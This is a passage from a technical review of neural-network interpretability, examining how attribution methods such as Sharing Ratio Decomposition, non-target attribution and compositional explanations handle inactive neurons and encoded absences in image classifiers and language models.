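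Szymanski and colleagues analyse the inactive neurons by keeping only the columns for those neurons. A column's values grow with the magnitude of the neuron's pre-activation, so neurons with pre-activations far below zero have the most influence. Unlike Insens, the method doesn't reduce the influence of neurons that rarely activate, so a dead neuron with a large negative pre-activation could dominate the result.

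Szymanski and colleagues show patterns from two layers of their CIFAR-10 network and say that the inactive neurons reveal fine details of what the network responds to. Their evidence is a figure with a few images. They repeated the comparison with untrained networks, but only for patterns from the output layer, where no ReLU applies, so it doesn't test the patterns from inactive neurons. The strongest output-layer pattern was similar with and without training, and they describe it as apparently an echo of the image.

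### Sharing Ratio Decomposition

Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), a method by Han and colleagues, aims to explain the score for a class. It treats the values of all channels at one position of a convolutional layer as a single vector, called a pointwise feature vector. Han and colleagues argue that neurons represent concepts jointly, so scoring them one by one can miss how they work together.

In their follow-up paper, Kim and colleagues give a practical reason for using vectors. Suppose one position contributes relevance of (1, −1) to two channels and another contributes (0.4, 0.4). The second position is more important if we add up the values (0.8 against 0), but the first is more important if we add up their absolute values (2 against 0.8). SRD doesn't need either rule because it calculates one share per position.

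The method works backwards from the last convolutional layer:

1. Take the vector of pre-activations vj at a position j and split it into the contributions uij from the positions i in the layer before. Each contribution is the vector of post-activations at i multiplied by the weights, plus part of the bias.
2. Calculate the sharing ratio, μij = (uij·vj) / (vj·vj). It measures how far the contribution points in the same direction as the whole vector. The ratios for all positions i add up to 1, and a contribution that points the other way has a negative ratio.
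3. Multiply the relevance of j by each ratio, and add up what position i receives from all later positions: Ri = Σj μij·Rj.

Repeating these steps down to the pixels produces a heatmap. One can also compute it forwards, starting with a map for each pixel that contains only that pixel. The map for a later position is the sum of the earlier maps, weighted by the sharing ratios. Han and colleagues prove that both directions give the same heatmap.

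An inactive neuron outputs zero, so it adds nothing to the contributions in step 1. It counts only on the receiving side, where its negative pre-activation is part of vj. Strong features that lead to an inactive neuron therefore help determine the shares under SRD. Achtibat and colleagues point out that under LRP, these features receive no relevance through that neuron.

### A worked example

Suppose a position has two channels and receives contributions of (3, −1) from position 1 and (1, −3) from position 2. They add up to (4, −4), so the second channel is inactive. The inner product of (4, −4) with itself is 32, and the sharing ratios are:

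- Position 1: (3·4 + (−1)·(−4)) / 32 = 16/32 = 50%
- Position 2: (1·4 + (−3)·(−4)) / 32 = 16/32 = 50%

If only the active channel counts, the ratios are 3/4 and 1/4, so position 1 receives 75% and position 2 receives 25%. Changing the contributions to the inactive channel shows how much influence it has:

| Contributions of positions 1 and 2 | Pre-activations | After the ReLU | Shares in SRD | Shares if only active channels count |
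|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) and (1, −3) | (4, −4) | (4, 0) | 50% and 50% | 75% and 25% |
| (3, −10) and (1, −30) | (4, −40) | (4, 0) | 25% and 75% | 75% and 25% |
| (3, 2) and (1, −6) | (4, −4) | (4, 0) | 12.5% and 87.5% | 75% and 25% |

The next layer receives (4, 0) in every row. In the first row, removing position 1's contribution would lower the active channel's output by 3, and removing position 2's would lower it by 1. The inactive channel would stay inactive either way. The split of 75% and 25% therefore matches these effects, unlike SRD's equal split.

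The effects would be the same in the second row, but SRD now reverses the ranking. SRD weights each channel by its squared pre-activation, so the inactive channel gets 1600/1616, or 99%, of the weight, even though the ReLU outputs zero for both −40 and −4.

In the third row, SRD has an advantage over methods that ignore inactive channels, because they miss that position 2 keeps the second channel off. Without position 2, the pre-activations would be (3, 2), and that channel would switch on. But the sharing ratios can't distinguish this case from the second row, where neither position is needed to keep the channel off.

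The sharing ratios also don't depend on how later layers use each channel. If two channels have pre-activations of the same size, they count equally, even if one strongly affects the score for "dog" and the other has no effect on any class. All the information about the class comes from the relevance that SRD assigns at the last convolutional layer.

### The last layer

Han and colleagues use a modified form of Grad-CAM to assign starting relevance at the last convolutional layer. At each position, they calculate the Grad-CAM value for every class, subtract the average over all classes from the value for the class of interest, and replace negative results with zero. For example, if the average at a position is 2, a value of 5 for "dog" gives a starting relevance of 3, and a value of 1 gives zero.

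This step removes positions that support all classes about equally and those that count against the class. It uses the layer's outputs, so an inactive channel adds nothing to the starting relevance. Pre-activations matter only in later steps.

### Results on photographs

Han and colleagues compared SRD with 13 other methods on ImageNet-S50, a set of 752 photographs with the outline of each object. Stopping the backward steps at different layers gives maps of 7 by 7, 28 by 28 or 224 by 224 positions, the last being the size of the image. The table shows three of their five measures:

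- Localization is the share of positive relevance that falls on the object.
- Fidelity sets 200 random pixels to zero and measures how well the sum of their relevance predicts the fall in the score, as a correlation.
- Instability measures how much the map changes when the image contains slight noise, so lower values are better.

| Method and map size | VGG16: localization | Fidelity | Instability | ResNet50: localization | Fidelity | Instability |
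|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRD, 224 | 0.561 | 0.069 | 0.099 | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.104 |
| Gradient, 224 | 0.394 | 0.093 | 0.181 | 0.370 | 0.063 | 0.172 |
| Guided Backpropagation, 224 | 0.480 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.498 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| LRP, 224 | 0.456 | 0.098 | 0.182 | 0.332 | 0.012 | 0.105 |
| FullGrad, 224 | 0.362 | 0.107 | 0.203 | 0.387 | 0.123 | 0.689 |
| SRD, 28 | 0.566 | 0.206 | 0.406 | 0.579 | 0.142 | 0.375 |
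| LayerCAM, 28 | 0.435 | 0.199 | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0.135 | 0.486 |
| SRD, 7 | 0.424 | 0.179 | 0.595 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM, 7 | 0.431 | 0.175 | 0.583 | 0.424 | 0.128 | 0.757 |
| ScoreCAM, 7 | 0.582 | 0.167 | 0.622 | 0.381 | 0.123 | 0.827 |

Guided Backpropagation and FullGrad are variants of the gradient method, and LayerCAM and ScoreCAM are related to Grad-CAM. The form of LRP used here passes relevance back only through positive contributions.

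SRD's clearest advantage is in localization. Its detailed maps place more relevance on the object than those of any other method at the same resolution, although ScoreCAM does better on VGG16 with a much coarser map. SRD also has the lowest instability, but only by 0.001 in each network. In the pointing game, which checks whether the strongest point of the map falls on the object or within 15 pixels of it, SRD's 28 by 28 version scored 0.948 on VGG16 and Grad-CAM scored 0.945, a difference of about two photographs.

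SRD's weak point is fidelity at full resolution, where it scored 0.069 on VGG16. That is below the plain gradient, LRP and FullGrad, and far below the 0.206 of its own 28 by 28 version. Resolution seems to matter more here than the choice of method. On VGG16, every 7 by 7 or 28 by 28 map scored at least 0.167, and no 224 by 224 map scored above 0.107. Neighbouring pixels probably have similar effects, so a smooth map may average out noise that a detailed one retains. Even at the best correlation, 0.206, relevance accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the score.

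### Manipulated images

A small change to an image can make its heatmap resemble a different image's while hardly changing the network's output. Han and colleagues tried this on VGG16 with 100 pairs of photographs. For each pair, they searched for a change to the first photograph that would make its heatmap look like the second's while keeping the class scores about the same. They allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

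They then compared each heatmap before and after the change by correlation and structural similarity. SRD's heatmaps changed less on both measures than those from gradients, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and LRP. In their example, only SRD still highlighted the goldfish in the original photograph.

For this test, Han and colleagues set all the starting relevances at the last layer to 1 so that Grad-CAM would not influence the result. The test therefore measures the sharing ratios, but in a simplified SRD that gives the same heatmap for every class. This version may be harder to manipulate than the full method because an attack can't alter fixed starting relevances.

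The test also doesn't show that inactive neurons make SRD robust. A gradient can jump when a neuron crosses zero, but a sharing ratio doesn't, because a channel's weight is its squared pre-activation, which is close to zero near the threshold. The ratio still wouldn't jump if SRD counted only active channels, as long as at least one stayed active.

### Other activation functions

SRD needs no changes to work with activation functions that let some negative values through. Han and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 with six activation functions and measured fidelity:

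| Activation function | SRD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.078 | 0.064 |
| ELU | 0.214 | 0.209 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| Swish | 0.194 | 0.171 |
| GELU | 0.128 | 0.095 |
| Tanh | 0.115 | 0.107 |

SRD came first every time, though by only 0.005 with ELU. With the five functions other than ReLU, a negative pre-activation usually produces a nonzero output, so later layers receive information about its size. That is a good reason to count the pre-activation, but it doesn't apply to ReLU. SRD's lead is no larger with ReLU than with several of the other functions, so the results don't suggest that the lead depends on neurons that output exactly zero.

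### Do the gains come from inactive neurons?

SRD differs from the other methods in several ways: it uses vectors, keeps negative contributions, includes inactive neurons and has its own rule for the last layer. To isolate the effect of inactive neurons, one would have to change only whether they are included and repeat the measurements. Han and colleagues produced a version of SRD based on post-activations, but they compare it with the original only in pictures.

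Kim and colleagues later measured the effect of the last-layer rule. They replaced it with ordinary Grad-CAM values, without subtracting the average or removing negative results, and left the other steps unchanged. All the maps in this table have the size of the image, and sparseness measures how concentrated the relevance is:

| Measure | VGG16: ordinary values | VGG16: full SRD | VGG16: best other method | ResNet50: ordinary values | ResNet50: full SRD | ResNet50: best other method |
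|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.906 | 0.925 | 0.892 | 0.918 | 0.953 | 0.938 |
| Localization | 0.490 | 0.561 | 0.480 | 0.507 | 0.576 | 0.498 |
| Sparseness | 0.746 | 0.788 | 0.711 | 0.596 | 0.724 | 0.741 |
| Fidelity | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.107 | 0.075 | 0.082 | 0.123 |
| Instability | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.104 | 0.105 |

The full SRD method leads in seven of the ten comparisons, but in only four with ordinary Grad-CAM values. Its lead in localization, its clearest advantage at this resolution, falls from 0.081 to 0.010 on VGG16 and from 0.078 to 0.009 on ResNet50. Nearly all of that lead therefore depends on the last-layer rule, in which inactive neurons play no role.

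The 7 by 7 maps support the same conclusion. A map of this size probably consists of little more than the starting relevances at the last layer, yet on ResNet50 it scores 0.544 for localization, compared with 0.424 for ordinary Grad-CAM.

LayerCAM is another useful comparison because, as Han and colleagues note, it ignores inactive neurons. At 28 by 28, SRD's fidelity is only 0.007 higher than LayerCAM's in each network. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that gain comes from inactive neurons.

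Counting inactive neurons may still help. With ordinary Grad-CAM values, SRD remains slightly ahead in localization, and the manipulation test gave good results without Grad-CAM. But either Han and colleagues' choice of vectors or the way they normalize the shares could explain both results. The published measurements therefore give no clear evidence that SRD works better because it includes inactive neurons.

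### Later work with SRD

The same group has continued to use parts of SRD. *Decompose the model* (2024) takes the vector at each position as its unit of analysis and uses SRD's maps to show which part of the image each vector represents. Kim and colleagues do the same for convolutional networks, but for vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, they use a version of LRP adapted to attention layers. No one appears to have published a numerical comparison of SRD with and without inactive neurons.

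Kim and colleagues chose integrated gradients to trace how concepts in one layer influence those in a later one. Using 100 photographs, they removed or added concepts in ResNet50 in order of importance and observed how strongly the later concept responded. Integrated gradients ranked the concepts better than gradient times input, DeepLIFT, LRP and a method based on Shapley values. They do not report a result for SRD in this test.

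## Neurons that respond to the absence of something

An image classifier can tell an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel by the presence of setter features and also by the absence of spaniel features. In the second case, a neuron that detects spaniel snouts affects the prediction by being inactive. Researchers can test for this by adding the missing feature and checking whether the score for "Irish setter" falls.

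### Definition and construction

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. Their definition refers to a neuron, an input and a concept, which can be any family of patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, such as pictures of dog snouts. Let z(x, 1) be the neuron's activation when the input x contains the concept, and z(x, 0) its activation when the same input lacks it. The neuron encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of x, if:

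z(x, 1) < z(x, 0)

To prove that networks can contain such neurons, Hesse and colleagues construct one from two parts:

- a negative weight from a neuron in the previous layer that detects the concept
- a positive drive from elsewhere, which switches the new neuron on when the detector is off

The drive can come from a detector of another concept, from an average over the previous layer, or from the bias. If a detector of setter ears provides the drive and a detector of spaniel snouts is connected through the negative weight, the neuron is active when there are setter ears and no spaniel snout.

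The score in the example network, s = 2·h1 − h2 − 1, has the same structure. h1 raises the score, and h2 lowers it when x1 + x2 is above 3. The score therefore encodes the absence of a large sum, and it stays positive at (1, 0) because h2 is inactive.

A neuron that encodes an absence is sometimes inactive itself. For example, ReLU(1 − 20x1), from the comparison of four inactive neurons, encodes the absence of x1. Its bias activates it when x1 is absent, but at (1, 0) x1 is present and switches it off.

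The definition is broad. Even h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) encodes the absence of x2, because x2 has a negative weight. Hesse and colleagues also give a more general version that uses pre-activations. Under that version, a neuron whose pre-activation falls from −1 to −5 also qualifies, although the next layer receives zero both times. Nearly every trained neuron will therefore encode the absence of something, so it is more useful to ask how much these absences affect predictions.

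### Why explaining the image itself is not enough

An attribution method usually explains the predicted class's score for a given image. A picture of a setter contains no spaniel snout, so there are no spaniel-snout pixels to highlight. The neuron that detects spaniel snouts is inactive, and most standard methods give it zero relevance. They attribute the score entirely to the features that raise it.

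Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute the attribution for a class on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. On a picture of a spaniel, the detector is on and lowers the score for "Irish setter", so the snout receives negative relevance for that class. The example network shows the same effect with (0, 0) as the reference, where s is −1:

| Input | Class | h1, h2 | Score for class A | Credit of h1 | Credit of h2 |
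|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | B | 1, 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

The first row gives no sign that h2 can affect class A. The second row does, because h2 is active there.

The method shows what an inactive neuron would do if it were on, but gives it no credit while it is off. The result for (3, 2) describes how the network treats class A in general. How much h2 contributed at (1, 0) still depends on the choice of reference.

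*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) corrected the map for the label a network chose by using the same image's maps for the other labels. Non-target attribution instead keeps the label fixed and changes the image.

### Searching for inputs that minimize a neuron

Feature visualization usually searches for the input that activates a neuron most. For a neuron that encodes the absence of a concept, that input contains as little of the concept as possible. Hesse and colleagues therefore search for the input x that minimizes the neuron's pre-activation z(x).

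Finding what suppresses a ReLU neuron requires minimizing its pre-activation, not its post-activation. Suppose that x1 and x2 can range from 0 to 3. The post-activation of h1 is zero whenever x1 is at most x2, so the empty input (0, 0) minimizes it just as well as (0, 3). The pre-activation is 0 at (0, 0) and −3 at (0, 3), so minimizing it shows that x2 suppresses h1.

Hesse and colleagues raise the same point about *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), a method that describes a neuron over its whole range of activations. In ReLU networks, the method uses post-activations, so it can't distinguish a concept that suppresses a neuron from one that merely fails to activate it.

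Neuroscientists face a similar limit with neurons that rarely fire. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded from two visual areas in macaques and trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's response to an image. They then used these networks to find the images that should activate each neuron most and least. Many neurons fired steadily even when the animal saw a grey screen. In these neurons, the predicted least activating images reduced firing below its normal rate, and the images for one neuron resembled one another. Neurons with little activity at rest could hardly fire less, and the networks predicted their weakest responses poorly. Like the positive drive in the construction by Hesse and colleagues, a steady firing rate makes suppression visible by providing activity that can be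 reduced.

### Two small test networks

Hesse and colleagues first tested both methods on networks small enough to inspect by hand. They modelled the first network on motion detection in fruit flies, in which rightward motion activates certain neurons and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so these neurons help the fly distinguish it from something moving to the right.

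The artificial version receives two consecutive video frames. Its first layer compares neighbouring pixels across the frames, with one channel for left-to-right motion and one for right-to-left motion. The first output subtracts the right-to-left channel from the left-to-right channel, and the second output averages the two channels.

Integrated gradients and the most activating image patch explained the second output correctly, but for the first output they showed only left-to-right motion, which is half of what that output computes. Non-target attribution gave right-to-left motion negative relevance, and the least activating patch also showed right-to-left motion. Hesse and colleagues had set the weights themselves, so they knew these results were correct.

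The second network learned its weights from 20,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image contained 8 to 12 coloured pixels that were not green, and half also contained one green pixel. The network had to determine whether the green pixel was present. Training did not always work, so Hesse and colleagues ran it five times and used the best result.

The output for "no green pixel" received a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from a channel that responds to green. Training therefore produced the same structure as in the paper's proof. Adding a green pixel to images without one lowered the average output from 0.22 to −0.11. Standard attribution highlighted only the other coloured pixels, which raise the output, while non-target attribution also identified the green pixel.

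The output for "green pixel" had negative weights from the red and blue channels, so it encodes the absence of those colours, although they carry no information about the class. A network can therefore encode an absence that doesn't help it tell the classes apart.

### Inserting patches into photographs

For larger networks, Hesse and colleagues tested whether a small patch could suppress a channel that was responding strongly. They used ImageNet photographs and the last layer before the classifier. For each channel, they selected the 100 photographs that activated it most and inserted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The least activating patches came from a search over the photographs. Random patches controlled for the damage that any inserted square would do. The table gives the average activation over all channels:

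| Network | Photograph unchanged | With a random patch | With a least activating patch | With a most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a least activating patch lowered the average by 68%, compared with 10% for a random patch. The effect increased with patch size, and at 64 by 64 pixels the average fell to −0.38 in VGG19 and −0.09 in ResNet-50.

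Averaging may cause some of this fall. The two convolutional networks compute a channel's value at many positions, and Hesse and colleagues average over all of them. Some of their results are negative, so they must have measured before any ReLU. A patch chosen for its very low pre-activation can therefore lower the average by adding negative numbers at the positions it covers, even if the channel responds just as strongly to the dog in the middle. In VGG19, a ReLU would set these negative numbers to zero before they reached the classifier. The problem may be greater for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, because they took the lowest value at any position, which could come from the patch itself.

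Hesse and colleagues repeated the test in earlier layers of ResNet-50. The least activating patches reduced the average from 0.08 to 0.02 in the first block of layers and from 0.18 to 0.03 in the last. In the two middle blocks, it fell only from 0.47 to 0.38 and from 0.26 to 0.18. They suggest that missing edges or colours are informative in early layers and missing objects in late ones, while the middle layers mainly combine features that are present.

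The effect of least activating patches differed statistically significantly from that of random patches in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that encoded absences are a systematic property of image classifiers. The broad definition makes this result less surprising, because a channel with both positive and negative weights will usually have some patch that lowers its activation. A network with random weights might also pass the test, but they don't report trying one.

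### Do absences change the prediction?

A fall in one channel's activation matters to a user only if it affects the output. For every validation photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the channel that contributed most to the prediction. They pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the border of the photograph. This changed the predicted class in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches.

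The 84% figure overstates the role of absence, because the patches can also add evidence for other classes. A piece of another dog's face may suppress a channel that supports "Irish setter", but it may also activate channels that support the other breed. To exclude this second effect, Hesse and colleagues capped each neuron's activation at its original value, presumably in the layer just before the output. The prediction then changed in 8.2% of cases with the least activating patches and 3.5% with random ones.

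Suppression alone therefore accounts for a difference of 4.7 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues call this a conservative estimate because they chose the patches for only one channel. Patches that suppressed several important channels might have a larger effect. The result still shows that most of the 84% depended on evidence for other classes.

They also examined which absences three channels of ResNet-50 encode. For each channel, the most activating patches came from one class, and the least activating patches often came from a related class. For example, a channel that supports "Border collie" responded least to patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed. This would be a sensible way to separate similar classes. However, they picked three of the eight least activating patches for each channel by hand to make the pictures more uniform, and the full sets for two of the channels contain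 several different concepts.

### A shortcut based on absence

The absence of something irrelevant can also mislead a classifier. In ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions. A network can learn to use a patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, and the lack of one as evidence that it is malignant.

Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They used 1,168 training images and 524 test images, with equal numbers of each class. Their main network was a ResNet-50 from the 2021 paper by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth. It had no bias terms, so only the image could activate a neuron that encodes an absence.

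A common remedy penalizes the network during training if it assigns relevance to the patch. This penalty usually covers only the correct class. The extended version also covers the other class:

loss = classification loss + λ·(|Abenign·P| + |Amalignant·P|) / |P|

P marks the pixels of the patch, Abenign and Amalignant are the attributions for the two outputs, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Only benign training images contain a patch, so Amalignant is a non-target attribution. It measures whether the patch lowers the score for "malignant". The version that penalizes only presence replaces Amalignant with a second Abenign, which keeps the penalty's total weight the same.

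The table shows accuracy averaged over five training runs. In the inverted test, the malignant images have patches and the benign ones don't:

| Training | Patches on benign images, as in training | Inverted | No patches | Malignant images with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 99% | 2% | 51% | 0% |
| Presence penalized | 92% | 41% | 77% | 17% |
| Presence and absence penalized | 89% | 59% | 81% | 43% |

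Without debiasing, the network relied almost entirely on the patch. Penalizing presence helped, but adding a patch to malignant lesions still reduced accuracy on them from 88% to 17%. The network was less likely to treat the patch as evidence for "benign", but the patch still lowered the score for "malignant". Penalizing both presence and absence raised the accuracy on these images to 43%.

On images without patches, the version with both penalties scored 81%, the same as a network trained on images with no bias. In the inverted test, however, a patch still caused it to classify more than half of the malignant lesions as benign, so some bias remained, although Hesse and colleagues take the 81% as a sign that they had removed it. The advantage over penalizing presence alone is much clearer in the inverted test, at 18 percentage points, than on images without patches, where it is four points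 and the five runs varied by about three.

The extra penalty also helped when only half of the training images had the bias. Accuracy in the inverted test was 41% without debiasing, 46% with only presence penalized and 64% with both penalties. For ViT-B/16, trained with the full bias, accuracy was 16%, 56% and 60%, so most of the improvement came from penalizing presence.

In all these tests, Hesse and colleagues chose the value of λ that worked best on unbiased data. Someone who has only biased images would have to choose λ another way and might get worse results.

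### Pertinent negatives

Earlier researchers looked for missing features in the input without asking which neurons were involved. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, took the idea of a pertinent negative from medicine and criminology. A pertinent negative is something whose absence is necessary for the conclusion. For example, cough, cold and fever could indicate flu or pneumonia, but a patient who has them without chills or sputum, the pertinent negatives, probably has flu.

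A pertinent negative is something missing from a handwritten 3 whose absence supports "3", whereas a part that LRP assigns negative relevance is present and counts against "3".

To find one, Dhurandhar and colleagues search for the smallest addition δ that changes the predicted class of an input x. They minimize:

c·f(δ) + β·‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ·‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The function f is the original class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, with a lower limit so that once another class leads, the search doesn't keep widening the gap. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and restore them. The last term is large if the autoencoder restores the changed image badly, which suggests that the image no longer resembles a digit. The numbers c, β and γ set the weight of each term. In one of the paper's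 examples, adding a short horizontal line at the top turns a 3 into a 5, so the explanation for "3" includes the absence of that line.

At (1, 0) in the example network, raising x2 to 0.5 is the smallest addition that changes the class. This lowers h1 from 1 to 0.5 and the score from 1 to 0, while h2 stays off. The absence of x2 was therefore necessary for class A, although no inactive hidden neuron was responsible. An explanation can include missing features without giving credit to any inactive neuron.

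A pertinent negative also isn't always an encoded absence in the output for the original class. The line above the 3 may lower the score for "3", or it may raise the score for "5" and leave the score for "3" unchanged. Only the first case meets Hesse and colleagues' definition of an encoded absence for the output "3". They separated these two effects in the patch test by preventing activations from rising.

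Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts to judge explanations for 45 invoices that a network had classified by risk of fraud. The experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives and 90.3% of the features the method gave as sufficient evidence. For one low-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was a supplier in a high-risk country. Adding the pertinent negatives changed the class every time on all three data sets because the method's search accepts only additions that do so.

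They expect such explanations to be most useful when the classes are close, such as flu and pneumonia. Inputs as different as a microwave and an aeroplane would have so many pertinent negatives that they would overwhelm the user.

Adding something to a photograph is harder to define than adding a line to a digit. On MNIST, a black pixel counts as empty and a brighter one as an addition. In natural images, black can be part of an object, so Hesse and colleagues point out that one can't tell whether a network relies on the black pixels or on something missing there. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested treating the most common pixel value in a colour image as empty. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) replaces this rule with attributes that people can name, such as a fringe, makeup or high cheekbones. It defines an addition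 as a change to the image that increases at least one attribute and decreases none.

With this method, they explained the prediction "not smiling" for one face by the absence of high cheekbones, and "melanoma" for a skin lesion by the lesion not being rounder. However, the search discourages removing features but doesn't prevent it, and one of their examples removes a fringe while adding a single hair colour. In their study with 200 people, participants preferred these explanations to heatmaps.

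### Logical NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe neurons with formulas that can contain NOT. One neuron in a network that recognises scenes received the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They found it by recording where the neuron's activation was among its highest 0.5% and comparing these places with human labels for water, colours and other concepts. For a formula L, the score is:

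(places where the neuron is high and L is true) / (places where the neuron is high or L is true)

The search keeps the ten best formulas, extends them with more concepts, and repeats. Mu and Andreas examined 128 neurons and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination. Of these, 10 had a formula of the form "A AND NOT B".

Adding "NOT blue" to a formula can raise its score merely because the neuron responds more weakly to blue water. A place just below the threshold and a place with a strongly negative pre-activation both count as "not high", so the score doesn't show whether blue suppresses the neuron. Hesse and colleagues tested for suppression by inserting patches of the concepts that followed NOT. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random ones. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with both. The NOT in these formulas therefore generally describes where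 a neuron responds rather than what suppresses it.

Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Here they used a different threshold, counting a neuron as high whenever its output was above zero, so the formulas describe when it is active and when it is inactive. One neuron tended to be active when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second. They excluded neurons that were active for fewer than 500 of the 10,000 sentence pairs, because many neurons were dead.

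Two later papers extend the search. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also describes lower ranges of activation, and reports that the lowest activations have different kinds of explanation from the highest. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a method that is guaranteed to find the best formula, but only for operators that give "false" when both of their inputs are false. This condition allows "water and not blue" but excludes "not blue" alone. Both papers still match activations to labels, which can't establish suppression without an intervention such as inserting a patch.

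### Limits that Hesse and colleagues acknowledge

Non-target attribution takes a lot of computation because it needs maps for many combinations of images and classes. It roughly doubled the computation needed for training in the skin-lesion study, which had only two classes. For ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues suggest first using the least activating patches to find a few promising images. In a trial with ResNet-50, negative relevance averaged 178 on images selected this way and 112 on random ones. Since the figure is high even for random images, some negative relevance is noise, and it is weak evidence of an encoded absence on its own.

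The definition compares two inputs that differ only in whether they contain the concept, but real photographs rarely allow such a comparison. Removing a snout, for example, means filling the gap with something else, which may have its own effect. Hesse and colleagues checked their approximation in the skin-lesion data by adding the colourful patch from the biased training images to malignant images. This lowered the output for "malignant" from −0.06 to −0.73, while inserting a least activating patch instead lowered it to −0.98. The two effects had the same direction but different sizes.

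They tested only image classifiers and left inhibition between concepts in language models to future work. They also mostly treat each neuron as if it represented its own concept. If a concept corresponds to a combination of neurons, the same definition can apply to the activation along that combination, but someone has to find the combination first.

Activation functions that are symmetric around zero, such as tanh, cause a different problem. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its pre-activation is negative, so a concept that lowers the pre-activation can at most reduce the output to zero. A tanh neuron can also output negative values, so it could represent a concept's presence with −1 and its absence with 1. The input that minimizes such a neuron's activation would then show the concept, and a researcher who expected the maximizing input to show it would misread the result.

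## Inactive features in explanations of language models

In language models with smooth activation functions, neurons almost never output exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for calling a neuron inactive. Many instead train an auxiliary network whose units do output exact zeros, and explain the model in terms of those units. These explanations usually include only the active units, which again raises the question of whether inactive units should get credit for the model's predictions.

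### Neurons that are nearly off

SiLU and GELU are two common smooth activation functions. SiLU multiplies the pre-activation x by σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). GELU multiplies x by the probability that a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution is below x.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
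| −1 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.000001 |

A neuron with a pre-activation of −1 therefore outputs a small negative number. One such output has little effect on a score, but 1,000 neurons that each output −0.1 and connect to the score with a weight of 0.05 together lower it by 5.

A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, g and u, and outputs SiLU(g)·u, so the sign of g does not show whether the neuron is having an effect. If g is −1 and u is 10, the gate is nearly closed but the output is −2.7. If g is 3 and u is 0.1, the gate is open but the output is only 0.29.

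In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero in a language model. Higher activations were easier to interpret, but the remaining neurons did substantially worse than the units of an auxiliary network on all their measures. Another approach is to leave out whatever isn't needed to produce the output, which can include neurons with activations far from zero. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) search for the part of a given size that best approximates the full model's output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reproduce the most likely next tokens.

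*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) avoids the threshold by comparing two prompts. It studies Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated SiLU neurons, on sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". A neuron's credit is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by a gradient. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.01 for "parents" and 2 for "parent", and raising its output by 1 lowers the lead of "are" over "is" by 1. Its credit for "are" is then (0.01 − 2)·(−1) = 1.99, although it is almost off for "parents". If the reference were zero instead of 2, its credit would be −0.01.

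Arora and colleagues reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly by keeping about 200 neurons chosen by such a comparison and setting all the others to their mean activations. They report that their findings also hold when they rank neurons with a reference of zero. If the model depended heavily on particular neurons staying near zero, leaving them out of the selection should have made the match worse, because setting them to their means would have partly activated them. But the ranking averages over 300 training examples, so a neuron that is nearly inactive for one sentence may still be selected because it is active for others. The result is therefore only weak evidence against giving credit to inactive neurons.

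### Sparse features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks to express the model's activations in terms of features, each of which corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and often to a concept that people can name. A sparse autoencoder computes its features from an activation vector x and then reconstructs x from them:

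f = ReLU(W·(x − b1) + b2)

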